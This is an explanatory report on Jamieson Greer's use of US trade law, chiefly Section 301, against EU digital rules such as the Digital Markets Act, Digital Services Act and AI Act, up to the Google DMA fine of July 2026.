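# Jamieson Greer and the US case against EU digital and AI rules as trade barriers

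## What the US Trade Representative can do and which EU rules are in dispute

The United States Trade Representative (USTR) is the cabinet-level official who negotiates US trade agreements and investigates foreign practices that may harm US commerce. The official's agency is also called USTR. Jamieson Greer has held the office since February 2025. Greer was a lawyer in the US Air Force and then in private trade practice before joining the first Trump administration as chief of staff to Robert Lighthizer, the Trade Representative who ran the tariff campaign against China. Before returning to government, Greer was a partner at the law firm King & Spalding.

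Much of Greer's dispute with the European Union concerns laws rather than tariffs. The Trump administration argues that the EU's rules on online platforms, digital markets and artificial intelligence, and some member states' taxes on digital revenue, are barriers to American companies. The EU responds that these are domestic laws that apply to any company operating in its market.

### The EU rules in dispute

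The Digital Markets Act (DMA) sets conduct rules in advance for "gatekeepers", platform companies that the European Commission, the EU's executive, has designated as large and entrenched. The Commission therefore does not have to prove harm to competition case by case. A gatekeeper may not rank its own services above those of rivals, may not combine personal data from separate services without the user's consent, and must let app developers tell customers about cheaper offers elsewhere. The maximum fine is 10 percent of worldwide annual turnover, or 20 percent for a repeated breach. Five of the first six gatekeepers were American: Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft. The sixth was ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok.

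The Digital Services Act (DSA) covers illegal content, transparency and systemic risk. It applies to almost every online intermediary with users in the EU, from web hosts to marketplaces, and larger services have more duties. Any hosting service must let people report illegal content and tell users why it removed their posts. Other EU and national laws define what is illegal. Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also assess the risks their services create, such as risks to elections or children, and pay for independent audits. Fines can reach 6 percent of worldwide annual turnover.

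The AI Act applies to companies that develop AI systems and organisations that use them professionally, including foreign ones whose systems reach the EU market. It bans a few practices, such as social scoring, and requires risk management, documentation and human oversight for "high-risk" uses like hiring and credit scoring. Developers of general-purpose models have separate duties on documentation and copyright, and must also test the most capable models for safety. Companies can be fined up to €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for a banned practice, and up to €15 million or 3 percent for most other breaches. The law came into force in August 2024, but its duties begin in stages, and the EU has since changed the timetable.

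Digital services taxes are national taxes on certain digital revenue of large companies, such as income from online advertising, whether or not the company makes a profit. France, Italy, Spain and Austria each have one. France set its rate at 3 percent in 2019, for groups with more than €750 million in worldwide digital revenue and €25 million in France. Companies that fail to pay face penalties under national tax law, with no headline fine comparable to those in the three EU laws. President Trump has threatened a 100 percent tariff on imports from EU countries that plan new taxes of this kind, according to Law360's *Trump Threatens 100% Tariff For EU Nations Planning DSTs*.

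### How a Section 301 case runs

Greer's main instrument against foreign rules is Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974. The statute, published in the United States Code as *Enforcement of United States Rights Under Trade Agreements* (2024), gives the power to the Trade Representative, who must follow any specific direction from the president. Under this law, the agency has to investigate before anyone pays a tariff, even if the president has already announced it on social media.

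Any interested person may file a petition to open a case, which the Trade Representative must accept or refuse within 45 days. The Trade Representative may also open a case without a petition after consulting the agency's advisory committees. On the day the case opens, the Trade Representative must normally ask the foreign government for consultations. If the complaint is based on a trade agreement and the talks fail, the matter goes to that agreement's dispute procedure.

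Interested persons then get at least 30 days' notice to present their views, and any of them can demand a public hearing. A committee of staff from several agencies runs the hearings and recommends a response, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974* (2026). If the matter is urgent, the Trade Representative can decide first and hear the public afterwards.

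The Trade Representative must normally act if a foreign practice breaches a trade agreement, or if it violates other international legal rights of the United States and burdens its commerce. The response must then match the harm in value. Action is discretionary if the Trade Representative, who also brings the complaint, finds that a practice is "unreasonable or discriminatory and burdens or restricts United States commerce" and that a response is appropriate. This discretionary test matters more for EU digital rules. A practice can be unreasonable without breaking any international rule if it is "otherwise unfair and inequitable", and "commerce" includes services and transfers of information. The EU could therefore show that the DMA treats companies alike whatever their nationality and breaches no treaty, and still lose the case.

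For a case that involves no trade agreement, the decision is due within 12 months of the opening.

Tariffs are the usual remedy. The law sets no maximum rate, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Section 301 Tariffs* (2026), and a tariff lapses after four years unless a petitioner or the domestic industry asks to keep it. The Trade Representative may also suspend trade concessions, or sign a binding agreement in which the foreign government drops the practice or offers compensation. The Trade Representative can also impose fees or restrictions on a foreign country's services, and can limit or refuse the federal licences its service companies need if the licence was granted or still pending on or after the date the case began. USTR threatened to use these powers over services on social media in December 2025, naming nine European companies.

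The response also does not have to target the sector that caused the complaint. Greer could answer a platform law with a duty on cars or wine. This matters a good deal in a dispute with the EU, which had a $237 billion goods surplus with the United States in 2024, according to USTR in the Federal Register (2026).

### The Brazil case

The investigation of Brazil went through all of these stages. Greer opened it on 15 July 2025, at Trump's direction, and asked Brazil for consultations the same day. The case covered digital trade and electronic payment services, along with preferential tariffs, anti-corruption enforcement, intellectual property, ethanol and illegal deforestation. USTR took written comments until 18 August and held a hearing on 3 September. The consultations did not take place until 15 and 16 April 2026, nine months after the request.

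On 1 June 2026, six weeks before the deadline, Greer determined that Brazilian practices in these areas were unreasonable and burdened US commerce. According to *United States of America*, an entry in Digital Policy Alert's tracker of digital regulation, USTR's digital objections were to orders that US social media platforms remove content and to preferential treatment for Pix, Brazil's instant payment system. A second round of consultation, on the proposed response, drew more than 360 written comments and 77 witnesses at a hearing on 6 and 7 July. On 15 July, USTR (2026) responded to the practices by announcing a 25 percent tariff on certain Brazilian goods, effective a week later according to EY's *USTR issues Notice of Action imposing 25% Section 301 tariffs* (2026). Greer accused Brazil of "punishing U.S. technology companies for refusing to censor political speech", a complaint that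 US officials also make about the DSA.

It has not produced a settlement. Harrison's *BRAZIL* (2026) reports that talks had stalled by late November 2026, when Greer proposed a further duty on sugar and an extra 10 percent on finished aircraft. The first tariff had not covered either product. Greer said the purpose was "to help bring Brazil to the table", as quoted in Xinhua's *U.S. proposes new tariffs on Brazilian imports* (2026). The sugar duty would be $0.44 to $0.60 per kilogram above Brazil's quota. Brazil calls it unacceptable, and the public has until 30 December to comment, according to The Rio Times' *US Weighs Higher Tariffs on Brazilian Sugar* (2026).

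An older group of digital cases ended without tariffs. In 2019 and 2020 the first Trump administration investigated digital services taxes in 11 jurisdictions and found that some discriminated against US firms. USTR immediately suspended its planned tariffs to leave time for an international agreement on taxing multinationals. The agreement stalled, and the United States withdrew from it in 2025. Based on these cases and the Brazilian one, a case about EU rules would probably lead to an adverse finding followed by more bargaining, but the EU has little basis for predicting how it would end.

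### Why the tool gained weight in 2026

During 2025 Trump imposed tariffs of 10 percent or more on most imports under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, a quicker route that requires no trade investigation or public hearing. The Supreme Court struck those tariffs down in February 2026, holding that the act does not authorize tariffs. Trump then used Section 122 of the Trade Act to put a 10 percent surcharge on imports from 24 February. The surcharge was limited to 150 days, which ran out in late July.

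After the ruling, USTR turned to Section 301 as the replacement. It said it would open investigations to "address many of the issues at the heart of the President's reciprocal tariff program" (quoted in Thompson Hine, 2026). In March Greer opened two sets of cases, both of which included the EU. One concerned excess manufacturing capacity in 16 economies, and the other concerned the failure of 60 economies to keep out goods made with forced labour.

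USTR finished the forced labour case as the surcharge expired. It set a tariff of 10 percent for economies that have an import ban but enforce it poorly, and 12.5 percent for those with no ban. It had placed the EU in the first group. The White House announced these tariffs on 23 July 2026, a day before Trump announced an investigation of EU fines on US technology companies (Superville and Binkley, 2026, *Trump says the US will investigate EU trade practices*). On 25 November, USTR announced findings on excess capacity against 14 economies (USTR, 2026). The EU's rate would be capped at 15 percent, and no duty would take effect before a public hearing on 25 January (Reuters, 2026, *US proposes tariffs over excess production*).

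The Congressional Research Service's list of Section 301 cases since 2025, updated on 2 November 2026, has six entries, none of them on EU digital rules. But the two broad cases have made Section 301 the main legal basis for the administration's tariffs, and importers can challenge that use of the statute in court. Critics say that a tariff on 60 economies at once stretches the statute so far that it would need clearer permission from Congress. Earlier cases typically dealt with one country. A case confined to the DMA would be much more like those, so it would probably be less vulnerable to that objection. Judges could still ask whether the evidence supports USTR's finding and whether the agency answered the comments it received. In the litigation over the China tariffs, the trade court found USTR's answers inadequate, gave it a second chance to explain, and then upheld the tariffs.

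### The memorandum and the joint statement

Both governments base their arguments on documents written in 2025. Trump signed the first, *Defending American Companies and Innovators From Overseas Extortion* (Federal Register, 2025), on 21 February, days before Greer took office. It commits the administration to respond with tariffs and other measures when a foreign government's taxes or regulations impose a burden on American companies that is "discriminatory, disproportionate, or designed to transfer significant funds or intellectual property" abroad.

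The word "disproportionate" widens the complaint. A rule that never mentions nationality can still fall mostly on American companies if they are the largest in the market, as is roughly the case under the DMA. Trump told the Trade Representative to decide whether to reopen the cases on the digital services taxes of France, Austria, Italy, Spain, Turkey and the United Kingdom, and to set up a channel for American businesses to report foreign rules that hurt them. He also ordered the Treasury, the Commerce Department and USTR to investigate whether any practice in the EU or the United Kingdom pushes US companies to moderate content or to undermine free speech. This describes the American objection to the DSA, though the memorandum doesn't name the DSA, the DMA or the AI Act. The memorandum sets out policy and makes no finding against any EU law. The administration still needs a statute such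 as Section 301 to impose a tariff.

The second document came out of the Turnberry agreement, the trade deal that Trump and Commission President Ursula von der Leyen reached in Scotland on 27 July 2025. Greer and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick negotiated the text with EU Trade Commissioner Maroš Šefčovič, according to Portugal Global. In the European Commission's *Joint Statement on a United States-European Union framework* (2025), dated 21 August, the United States accepts a tariff ceiling of 15 percent on most EU goods. In point 17, both sides "commit to address unjustified digital trade barriers". The Trump administration's *Joint Statement Between the United States and the European Union* (2025) uses the same wording.

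In the statement, the EU confirms that it will not adopt network usage fees, which are charges on content companies for the traffic they send over telecom networks, and both sides commit not to put customs duties on electronic transmissions. The statement does not define a digital trade barrier, specify what would make one unjustified or who would decide, or set a date for addressing such barriers. It also does not mention any of the three EU laws or digital services taxes.

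Points 10 to 12 of the statement name the EU's deforestation regulation, its carbon border levy and its two directives on corporate sustainability, and attach a promise to each. They don't mention the DMA or the DSA, which is good evidence that the EU did not agree to change them. Šefčovič said on the day of publication that the digital laws had been "kept out of the trade talks" (Brussels Signal, 2025). The same article cites the *Financial Times* as reporting that the US considered these laws to be among the non-tariff barriers under negotiation, and that this disagreement had helped delay the statement. The phrase in point 17 let both sides sign, but Washington could still call any later fine on an American platform an unjustified barrier, and Brussels could reply that it had promised nothing about fines.

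## The steel offer and the threat to nine European companies, late 2025

On 5 September 2025, two weeks after the joint statement, the Commission fined Google €2.95 billion for favouring its own online advertising technology services at the expense of rival suppliers, advertisers and publishers (European Commission, *Commission fines Google €2.95 billion over abusive practices in online advertising technology*, 2025). Google had 60 days to explain how it would end its conflicts of interest in that business. Crofts and Hirst (2025), in *Google fined EUR2.95 billion as EU adtech probe overcomes hiccup*, report that a first attempt to adopt the decision failed four days before the fine because of sensitivities in EU-US trade.

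The Commission based this fine on the EU's ordinary antitrust rules, which require it to prove an abuse first. It did not use the DMA or the DSA, so it could have fined Google even if the EU had repealed both laws that summer.

Trump responded the same day, calling the EU's actions discriminatory. He wrote that, if they continued, he would be "forced to start a Section 301 proceeding to nullify the unfair penalties", as quoted by Quartz. Section 301 lets the United States retaliate, but only the Commission or the EU's courts can withdraw a Commission fine. Google said it would appeal. Trump did not carry out the threat that autumn.

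### The Brussels meeting of 24 November

Greer and Lutnick travelled to Brussels on 24 November, their first official visit since the Turnberry agreement in July, and had lunch with the trade ministers of the 27 member states. The Europeans wanted relief on steel and aluminium, on which US duties had stayed at 50 percent despite the agreement.

At the press briefing afterwards, Lutnick said that if the EU found a "balanced approach" to its digital rules, "we will, together with them, handle the steel and aluminium issues", as quoted in Eurometal's *EU-US steel pact hinges on digital rules*. The EU would have to act first. He wanted rules that the United States was "comfortable with", and he wanted the EU to resolve its outstanding cases against American companies.

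It isn't clear how much change would have been enough. Lutnick did not want the EU to eliminate its rules, according to *US administration presses EU for big-tech* (De La Feld, 2025). But in a television interview the same day, he described talks about rolling them back in exchange for "a cool steel and aluminum deal", according to *Lutnick Says EU Must Ease Tech Rules for Lower Steel Tariffs* (Bloomberg, 2025). The demand about pending cases was in one respect harder to meet than a change in the law, because the Commission has to decide each case on the evidence about one company and would struggle to justify dropping a case in exchange for a lower steel tariff.

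Greer's remarks were about the rules themselves. Eurometal, De La Feld and Corlin (2025), in *US to cut steel tariffs only if EU agrees*, all report that Greer called enforcement "quite aggressive". He added that the fines could be large and that American companies sometimes "feel like the goal posts are moved". De La Feld also reports Greer's remark that the EU often sets thresholds at a level where the DMA and similar rules affect almost only US companies. Greer wanted to ensure that EU laws did not affect those companies' global revenues. Fortnam (2025), in *Greer, Lutnick optimistic EU will address digital issues, won't move on steel*, reports that Greer and Lutnick were both hopeful of progress, but attributes the condition on steel to Lutnick.

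The Commission could respond to the complaint about enforcement with smaller fines or clearer guidance. The separate complaint was about thresholds, which are part of the law, so changing them would take new legislation.

Šefčovič replied at the briefing that the rules were "not discriminatory" and not aimed at American companies. When reporters asked whether the rules were a red line, he would not comment and spoke of finding ways to "launch this process on the digital matters", according to eNCA's *US tells EU to rethink tech rules to secure lower steel duties*. A Commission spokesperson later responded to the point about global revenues by saying, "Our rules apply only within the EU."

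Teresa Ribera, the Commission vice-president responsible for competition, rejected Lutnick's offer that evening. "The European digital rulebook is not up for negotiation," she said, as quoted in Bloomberg's *EU Rejects US Demand to Ease Tech Rules for Lower Steel Tariffs* (2025). In an interview with Politico, she called the offer "blackmail".

Four days after the meeting, Thomas reported in *EU To Dilute Digital Act Despite Tough Words*, citing officials, that the Commission would probably keep trying to calm American concerns about the DMA and DSA despite Ribera's hard line. The Council of the EU's official account of the meeting, *Foreign Affairs Council (Trade), 24 November 2025* (2025), covers overcapacity, supply chains and the joint statement but does not mention digital rules.

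The EU's Anti-Coercion Instrument, adopted in 2023, allows it to retaliate when another country applies or threatens a trade measure to make the EU or a member state change its laws. Retaliation can include tariffs and limits on services, investment and access to public contracts. Schild (2025), in *US Coercion and EU Responses*, argues that the American threats meet the definition. Because the definition covers applying a measure as well as threatening one, it arguably also covers Lutnick's offer to lower an existing tariff. The United States had imposed that tariff on national security grounds, but Lutnick had now made a change in EU rules a condition for lowering it. Schild still doubts that retaliation would be wise, because the United States could escalate further by exploiting Europe's dependence on it for military protection.

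### The X fine and Greer's reading of the trade deal

On 5 December the Commission fined X, Elon Musk's social network, €120 million. This was its first decision finding a breach of the DSA (Pingen, 2026, *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*). The Commission found that X's paid blue checkmark deceived users, that its public database of advertisements was inadequate, and that it had put up unnecessary barriers to researchers' access to data.

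Secretary of State Marco Rubio and Vice President JD Vance condemned the decision as an attack on American technology companies, according to the German Marshall Fund's *TransatlanTech Insider* (2025). Many American public figures also called it an attack on free speech. Markeviciute (2025) finds the free speech claim unconvincing in *US threatens European companies. Why it may not have the desired effect*, because all three breaches concern transparency. The decision did not penalise X for leaving any particular post online.

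Greer took a different approach on 10 December at the Atlantic Council, a think tank in Washington. The moderator, Greg Ip of *The Wall Street Journal*, mentioned the X fine and asked whether the EU's digital enforcement would affect the tariff talks. Greer did not say yes or no, but said the joint statement contained "language about no discrimination against US digital actors" and about fair treatment. He was disappointed to have seen "zero moderation" since the statement in how the EU applied "the DMA and now the DSA".

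The text gives this reading little support. Point 17 refers to "unjustified digital trade barriers" but not to discrimination or fair treatment. Greer could argue that a discriminatory rule is an unjustified barrier, but he would then have to show that the rule discriminates, which a fine on an American company does not prove. He also acknowledged that the two sides had quite different ideas of fair treatment.

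Šefčovič had said before the November meeting that the EU "is honouring its commitments", as quoted in The Brussels Times' *EU honouring trade commitments, but US pushing to scrap its digital laws*. After Greer's remarks, European officials responded that they were only applying existing rules and had begun to delay or ease upcoming ones, for the sake of competitiveness and not because of American pressure, according to Semafor's *US 'disappointed' with EU over Big Tech treatment* (2025). This only partly answers the charge of "zero moderation", because the November package of changes dealt mainly with data protection and AI, whereas Greer was talking about the DMA and DSA.

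More broadly, Greer argued that internet companies work across borders, so strict rules in one market affect them everywhere. He compared this to California setting car emissions rules for the whole United States. He admitted that Congress had not yet settled how to regulate the industry, but said "we're not going to allow that regulation to be outsourced".

The Commission's reply that its rules apply only within the EU is legally correct, but a company may find it cheaper to run one version of a product worldwide than to maintain a separate European one. It can still choose to split the product by region. Apple changed its App Store policy in the EU to let developers tell customers about offers elsewhere, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Trump administration threatens Spotify, other EU firms over 'discriminatory' EU enforcement action*. Greer's argument is therefore strongest for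 services that are hard to split this way.

In that answer, Greer hoped for "constructive discussions" and made no threat. He also said the EU's approach would be easier to accept if the EU had digital champions of its own, "but they don't". Six days later, USTR published a list of large European service companies.

### The post of 16 December

The day before that post, Šefčovič told Bloomberg TV that the EU had adopted its regulations democratically and would "protect our tech sovereignty". News reports on the post also quoted the remark, but Bloomberg's *EU Pushes Back Against US Effort to Change Bloc's Tech Rules* (2025) shows that he was responding to the American position on steel.

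USTR published its threat on X on 16 December. It accused the EU and certain member states of "discriminatory and harassing lawsuits, taxes, fines, and directives" against American service providers. Smith (2025), in *The Trump administration says it could go after Spotify*, attributes the words to Greer personally, but the copy in Neowin's *US warns EU of retaliatory action over "discriminatory" tech policies* shows that they appeared on the agency's account.

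USTR made the charge broadly, without naming a law or case. "Fines" presumably covers those on Google and X, as well as the DMA fines of €500 million on Apple and €200 million on Meta earlier in the year. "Taxes" must mean national digital services taxes, because the EU does not levy one. "Directives" is harder to interpret. In EU law, a directive is an act that member states write into their own legislation, while the DMA, DSA and AI Act are regulations, which apply directly. USTR may have meant orders to companies.

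USTR also complained that it had raised these concerns for years "without meaningful engagement or basic acknowledgement". That claim is hard to reconcile with the talks of the previous month, when Greer and Lutnick met 27 trade ministers, Šefčovič and the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen. The EU discussed the concerns with them but did not make the changes they wanted.

The agency then contrasted the treatment of American companies with the freedom that European ones enjoy in the United States. It named nine that had benefited:

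| Company | Main business | Headquarters |
|---|---|---|
| Accenture | Consulting | Ireland |
| Amadeus | Travel technology | Spain |
| Capgemini | IT services | France |
| DHL | Logistics | Germany |
| Mistral | AI models | France |
| Publicis | Advertising | France |
| SAP | Business software | Germany |
| Siemens | Industrial technology | Germany |
| Spotify | Music streaming | Sweden |

The US Trade Representative put the words "among others" before the names, according to a repost of its text, which meant the agency could add more. It did not accuse any of the nine of wrongdoing or explain how it had chosen them.

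The companies' views on regulation do not explain why they were chosen. Mistral was one of the most outspoken critics of the AI Act while the EU was debating it, and Siemens and SAP had called for a revision of the law in July 2025, as Markeviciute notes. But Spotify had criticized Apple's plan for complying with the DMA as inadequate. National taxes do not explain the choice either, since Italy and Austria tax digital revenue but no Italian or Austrian company is on the list.

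USTR wrote that if the EU persisted, the United States would use "every tool at its disposal to counter these unreasonable measures". It noted that American law permits "fees or restrictions on foreign services, among other actions". The post did not mention Section 301, but its wording closely follows that statute.

The last sentence extended the threat to "other countries that pursue an EU-style strategy in this area". Ronan Murphy of CEPA, a Washington think tank, points to South Korea's version of the DMA as the latest example of EU rules spreading. He also notes that one day earlier the United States had paused a technology agreement with the United Kingdom, citing a lack of progress on trade barriers that included digital taxes. A warning may have more effect in countries still drafting their rules than in the EU, which had already adopted its main laws and, as Markeviciute observes,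 cannot simply cancel them.

Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier responded to the charge of discrimination by saying that EU rules "apply equally and fairly to all companies operating in the EU", as quoted in Reuters' *US threatens countermeasures on European service providers after EU fines* (2025). The Commission had some evidence for this, since it had also investigated Chinese-owned TikTok under the DSA and secured commitments from the company to comply that December. But one case cannot show that the Commission is equally strict with everyone. Regnier's reply also did not address the complaint about taxes, which are a matter for the member states that levy them.

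### How a fee on services differs from a tariff on goods

Customs officials collect tariffs at the border based on a product's type, value and country of origin, but services don't pass through customs, whether Capgemini is advising an American bank or Spotify is streaming a song. To target these services, the government has to design a fee or restrict what the company may do, for instance through a federal licence it needs. USTR did not suggest a rate for any fee or say what it would charge for.

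Unlike a tariff on cars, which affects every European carmaker that exports to the United States, a threat against services can also single out companies. USTR's list gave nine companies in five countries a reason to lobby their own governments. Markeviciute expects such threats to backfire by strengthening Europeans who want larger fines and new taxes on American firms and weakening moderates who agree that the EU regulates too much. Murphy reports that EU officials privately considered Washington's open attacks more likely to hinder than help their efforts to cut regulation.

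The 15 percent ceiling in the joint statement applies to goods, so a fee on consulting or software would not breach it. The EU would surely still see such a fee as an attack on the deal.

The United States also has more to lose in services. The EU's goods surplus gives Washington more trade to tax, but the United States has a services surplus of more than €148 billion, by Markeviciute's figure. If the EU retaliated in kind, through the Anti-Coercion Instrument or otherwise, it could target the technology companies that USTR wanted to protect. That makes the threat against the nine companies less credible than one against European cars or wine.

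### What became of the threat

Bloomberg reported on the day of the post that the United States was preparing a Section 301 investigation. The version reprinted in Accounting Today, *US threatens to retaliate against EU firms over digital tax*, attributes this only to an unnamed person familiar with the matter. The report was plausible because the post closely followed the statute, and Murphy also thought an investigation was the likely first step.

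Greer kept talking to the EU in the meantime. Bloomberg's *US Trade Chief Criticizes EU, India as Negotiations Drag On* (2025) reports that he spoke with Šefčovič on 18 December and repeated his "strong concerns" that the EU's regulation of American technology companies was discriminatory.

Trump announced an investigation in July 2026, seven months after the post, in response to another fine on Google. He threatened a "substantial" tariff, which Transport Topics' *Trump threatens EU tariffs after Google fine* describes as a tariff on European goods. The Congressional Research Service's November list still showed no case on EU digital rules, so USTR could not yet use Section 301 against the nine companies over those rules.

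## The Digital Markets Act dispute and the investigation announced in July 2026

In April 2026 Greer set out his case against the DMA at the Hudson Institute, a think tank in Washington. He said European ambassadors kept telling him that the law applied equally to everyone, but he argued that it covered companies "only if they make above a certain amount globally" and "have business models that happen to track U.S. company business models". *Jamieson Greer on Not Getting Fooled by Discriminatory EU Tech Regulations* (2026), a post on the International Economic Law and Policy Blog, reproduces the exchange.

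Greer also complained that the EU had decided that "bigger is bad" without considering what Europeans gain from free services and more productive software. This is an objection to the quality of the law and would apply equally if every gatekeeper were European. The charge of discrimination depends instead on the thresholds and the business models.

### Who meets the thresholds

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank whose donors have included large American technology companies, sets out the Digital Markets Act's thresholds in *The Case for Using Section 301 to Retaliate Against Discriminatory EU Policies* (2026). A company meets the financial test if its yearly EU turnover has been at least €7.5 billion for three years running, or if its market capitalisation reached €75 billion in the most recent year. It must also run a "core platform service",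 such as a search engine or a social network, with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and 10,000 business users a year.

Greer's phrase "a certain amount globally" is therefore only half right. The turnover test counts only EU sales, but market capitalisation is a worldwide figure, so a company with modest European sales can still qualify if its market capitalisation is high enough.

The seven gatekeepers are Amazon, Apple, Booking Holdings, ByteDance, Google, Meta and Microsoft (Foo, 2026, *US lawmakers urge Trump to act against EU tech rules*). ITIF counts five as American and treats Booking.com, the Amsterdam travel site, as the only one based in the EU. But the site's parent, Booking Holdings, is an American company headquartered in Connecticut. By ownership, six gatekeepers are American, one is Chinese and none is European, so ITIF's count slightly understates its case.

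The effect that Greer describes is real, but it is weaker evidence that the EU designed the law to produce it, because the largest platforms are mostly American and any law about them would mostly cover American companies. ITIF notes that some proposals modelled on the DMA in other countries lack high revenue thresholds and may catch smaller domestic companies. Lowering the EU's thresholds would likewise bring in more European firms. That would answer the complaint about discrimination, but Google and the other American companies already covered would have the same duties as before.

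Greer's point about business models is harder to dismiss. The DMA covers a fixed list of services, including search, social networks, messaging, video sharing, browsers, operating systems and online advertising. Music streaming is not on the list, so the law does not cover Spotify's main business, however large it grows. Greer could argue that European legislators wrote the list to fit American products. The EU's reason is that other businesses depend on the listed services to reach their customers, as Spotify depends on Apple's and Google's app stores. The omission also does not favour Spotify over its American rival Apple Music, which is not a gatekeeper service either.

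### Unequal effect or discriminatory design

The blog post asked what standard Greer was applying. If any unequal effect on American companies makes a rule discriminatory, governments lose much of their freedom to regulate at home, and the same test could cause trouble for American environmental laws. If Greer instead meant that something in the DMA's design favours European companies over American competitors, the post asked what he would look for as proof. Greer's remarks at Hudson fit either reading.

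Katherine Tai, Trade Representative under President Biden, took a narrower view, saying that officials had to recognise that a measure with an apparently discriminatory effect might not have a discriminatory intent. By that standard, the gatekeeper list would be a reason to investigate the legislators' intent but would not be enough for a finding of discrimination. The blog post calls Greer's position a significant departure from Tai's.

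The Commission's reply had not changed since December. Michael McGrath, the EU commissioner for democracy and the rule of law, repeated to Fox Business in *Trump administration warns EU's $1B fine against Google threatens US-European trade relationship* that EU legislation applies to companies whether they are Chinese, European or American. This is true, but it mainly answers a charge Greer did not make, since he had already granted that the DMA is neutral on its face. A better reply would explain why the EU chose those thresholds and those services.

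Section 301 would not require Greer to prove discrimination, because it also covers practices that are merely "unreasonable". ITIF cites the Congressional Research Service's view that finding a burden on US commerce may require less proof of injury than other trade laws do. The dispute over discrimination matters more in negotiations, where Greer needs the Commission to accept that something needs fixing.

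### The talks of spring 2026

At the Hudson Institute, Greer said the United States was discussing the DMA with the Commission "really, for the first time ever", after years of stonewalling. That seems inconsistent with the Brussels meetings of November 2025, where both sides discussed digital rules at length, unless he meant detailed talks about the DMA itself. He also said that the phrase "unjustified digital trade barriers", which appears in a promise in the joint statement, "means something different to me" than to the Commission, "which is a problem".

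Steve Forbes, the publisher, pressed Greer in an op-ed that day to start a Section 301 case at once. Greer said his goal was for American companies to operate in Europe as freely as European ones do in the United States. If they could not, he said, "then we will control European service providers in the United States". This repeated the threat of the previous December more plainly.

At a House budget hearing on 16 April, Representative Ben Cline, a Virginia Republican, listed the DMA, digital services taxes and several other EU measures, and asked how Greer's budget would support action against all of them. Greer replied that his services and investment office was compiling an inventory of unfair foreign laws and practices. He said that each Section 301 case takes a policy official, one or two lawyers and a political appointee, and that he would need money to hire them. He also said he wanted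 Congress, not foreign jurisdictions, to decide "how American tech companies are controlled".

Six days later Greer told the House Ways and Means Committee, "We have certain Section 301 potential actions in draft." According to The Korea Times' *USTR seeks 'outcomes' on digital regulation with S. Korea, Australia, EU*, he said he did not want "tariffs just for tariffs' sake" and would rather negotiate. His example of a good outcome was France, which had held off on a proposal to raise its digital services tax to 6 percent. "We've helped prevent that," he said. He offered no evidence that American pressure had stopped the increase, and he acknowledged that the existing tax was still in place.

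After several days of meetings in Washington, Šefčovič proposed a "digital dialogue" but ruled out concessions on EU laws: "We cannot give anything that concerns our legislation, but we are ready to talk." Corlin and Tadeo report in *We are ready to discuss digital rules with the US* that he named fair competition and what children see on their screens as common concerns. The Americans did not want to revive the Trade and Technology Council, the formal forum of the Biden years, and preferred direct talks on specific issues. US tariffs on European steel and aluminium stayed at 50 percent.

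Šefčovič's condition allowed the Commission to enforce the laws more leniently, so a dialogue could help with Greer's complaints about enforcement but not with those about the thresholds.

### The case for an investigation

ITIF published its argument for using Section 301 in June, while the two sides were setting up the dialogue. It wanted a negotiated solution first and an investigation only if the talks failed. An investigation would gather evidence and lead to a formal determination, which ITIF thought would give the United States leverage and might start a serious discussion of the DMA. It saw a strong case for starting the investigation with a private petition.

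Much of the argument concerns how the DMA works. ITIF objects that the law applies without proof of dominance or harm, and that a gatekeeper cannot defend a banned practice by showing that it helps competition. It also argues that duties to redesign products, share data and open up technology may pass valuable know-how to competitors, including Chinese ones. Other countries are copying the model. Japan and the United Kingdom have similar laws, and Brazil and South Korea are considering them.

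Most of these are reasons to think the DMA is a bad law. The claim that it also discriminates against American firms rests on the gatekeeper list, which raises the blog author's question about effect and design. ITIF says the EU should expect retaliation for rules that overwhelmingly target American firms "in design or application", a standard that unequal results alone could meet.

The report also has a section on possible ways to threaten retaliation and an appendix listing luxury goods and vehicles. According to ITIF, the United States exported more than $191 billion in digitally deliverable services to the EU in 2022 and had a surplus of $104 billion. ITIF cites these figures to show how much is worth defending, but they also indicate how much the EU could target in retaliation.

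### 21 to 24 July 2026

On 21 July Foo reported that 25 House Republicans had written to Trump urging him to act against the EU's digital rules. Seven of them sat on the House trade subcommittee, including its chair, Adrian Smith. If dialogue did not "deliver quickly", the signatories wanted the United States to use all available tools, including Section 301, and to make clear that it could limit the EU's access to the American market.

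The letter added two arguments to Greer's, one of them about cloud computing. The Commission can use a market investigation to designate a service that falls below the DMA's numerical thresholds, and it opened such investigations into the cloud units of Amazon and Microsoft in November 2025. The lawmakers said designation would impose burdens that European and Chinese cloud companies would not face. These investigations are a better example of possible discrimination than the thresholds, because the Commission chooses whom to examine, though it still has to justify the choice with evidence about each service.

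The lawmakers also asked why Amazon, Apple and Meta were gatekeepers when the Chinese shopping platforms Temu and AliExpress were not. Foo says designation depends on the number of users in Europe. The DMA also requires 10,000 business users established in the EU, so a marketplace whose sellers are mostly in China could have very many users in Europe and still miss that threshold. That would be odd for a law about powerful platforms, but it would not favour European companies.

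Two days later the Commission fined Google €890 million, or about $1 billion, under the DMA for favouring its own services in search results and keeping app developers on Google Play from steering customers to cheaper offers elsewhere. It also threatened daily fines if Google did not comply, according to The Irish Times' *EU fines Google €890m in test of Donald Trump's threats* (2026). Semafor's *EU slaps Google with record $1 billion antitrust fine* calls the amount a record. That can be true only of DMA fines, because Google's advertising technology fine the previous September was more than three times as large. The new fine was about a quarter of one percent of the $403 billion in revenue that Google's parent, Alphabet, had in 2025, and the legal maximum is 10 percent.

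Ribera defended the decision on behalf of consumers. Superville and Binkley report her saying that "the best products should succeed because they're better", and not because they belong to the company that runs the search engine. Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, replied that the DMA forces Google to remove features Europeans love, such as instant prices for hotels and flights, and to dismantle safety protections on Google Play. He blamed "a small group of self-serving complainants". The decision can also benefit American companies, because it lets an American app developer tell its EU customers about a cheaper offer.

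The same day, in USTR's *Ambassador Greer Issues Statement on the European Union Creating Uncertainty* (2026), Greer described the fine as the latest step in an "increasingly aggressive approach" to American technology companies. He also objected to two other recent DMA actions, on Google's Android operating system and its search service, which he called "de facto forced technology transfer and intellectual property theft". The DMA does require gatekeepers to open some of their technology and data to rivals. Whether that amounts to theft depends on the terms, but "theft" is an unusual word for a duty that a legislature imposes openly on every gatekeeper.

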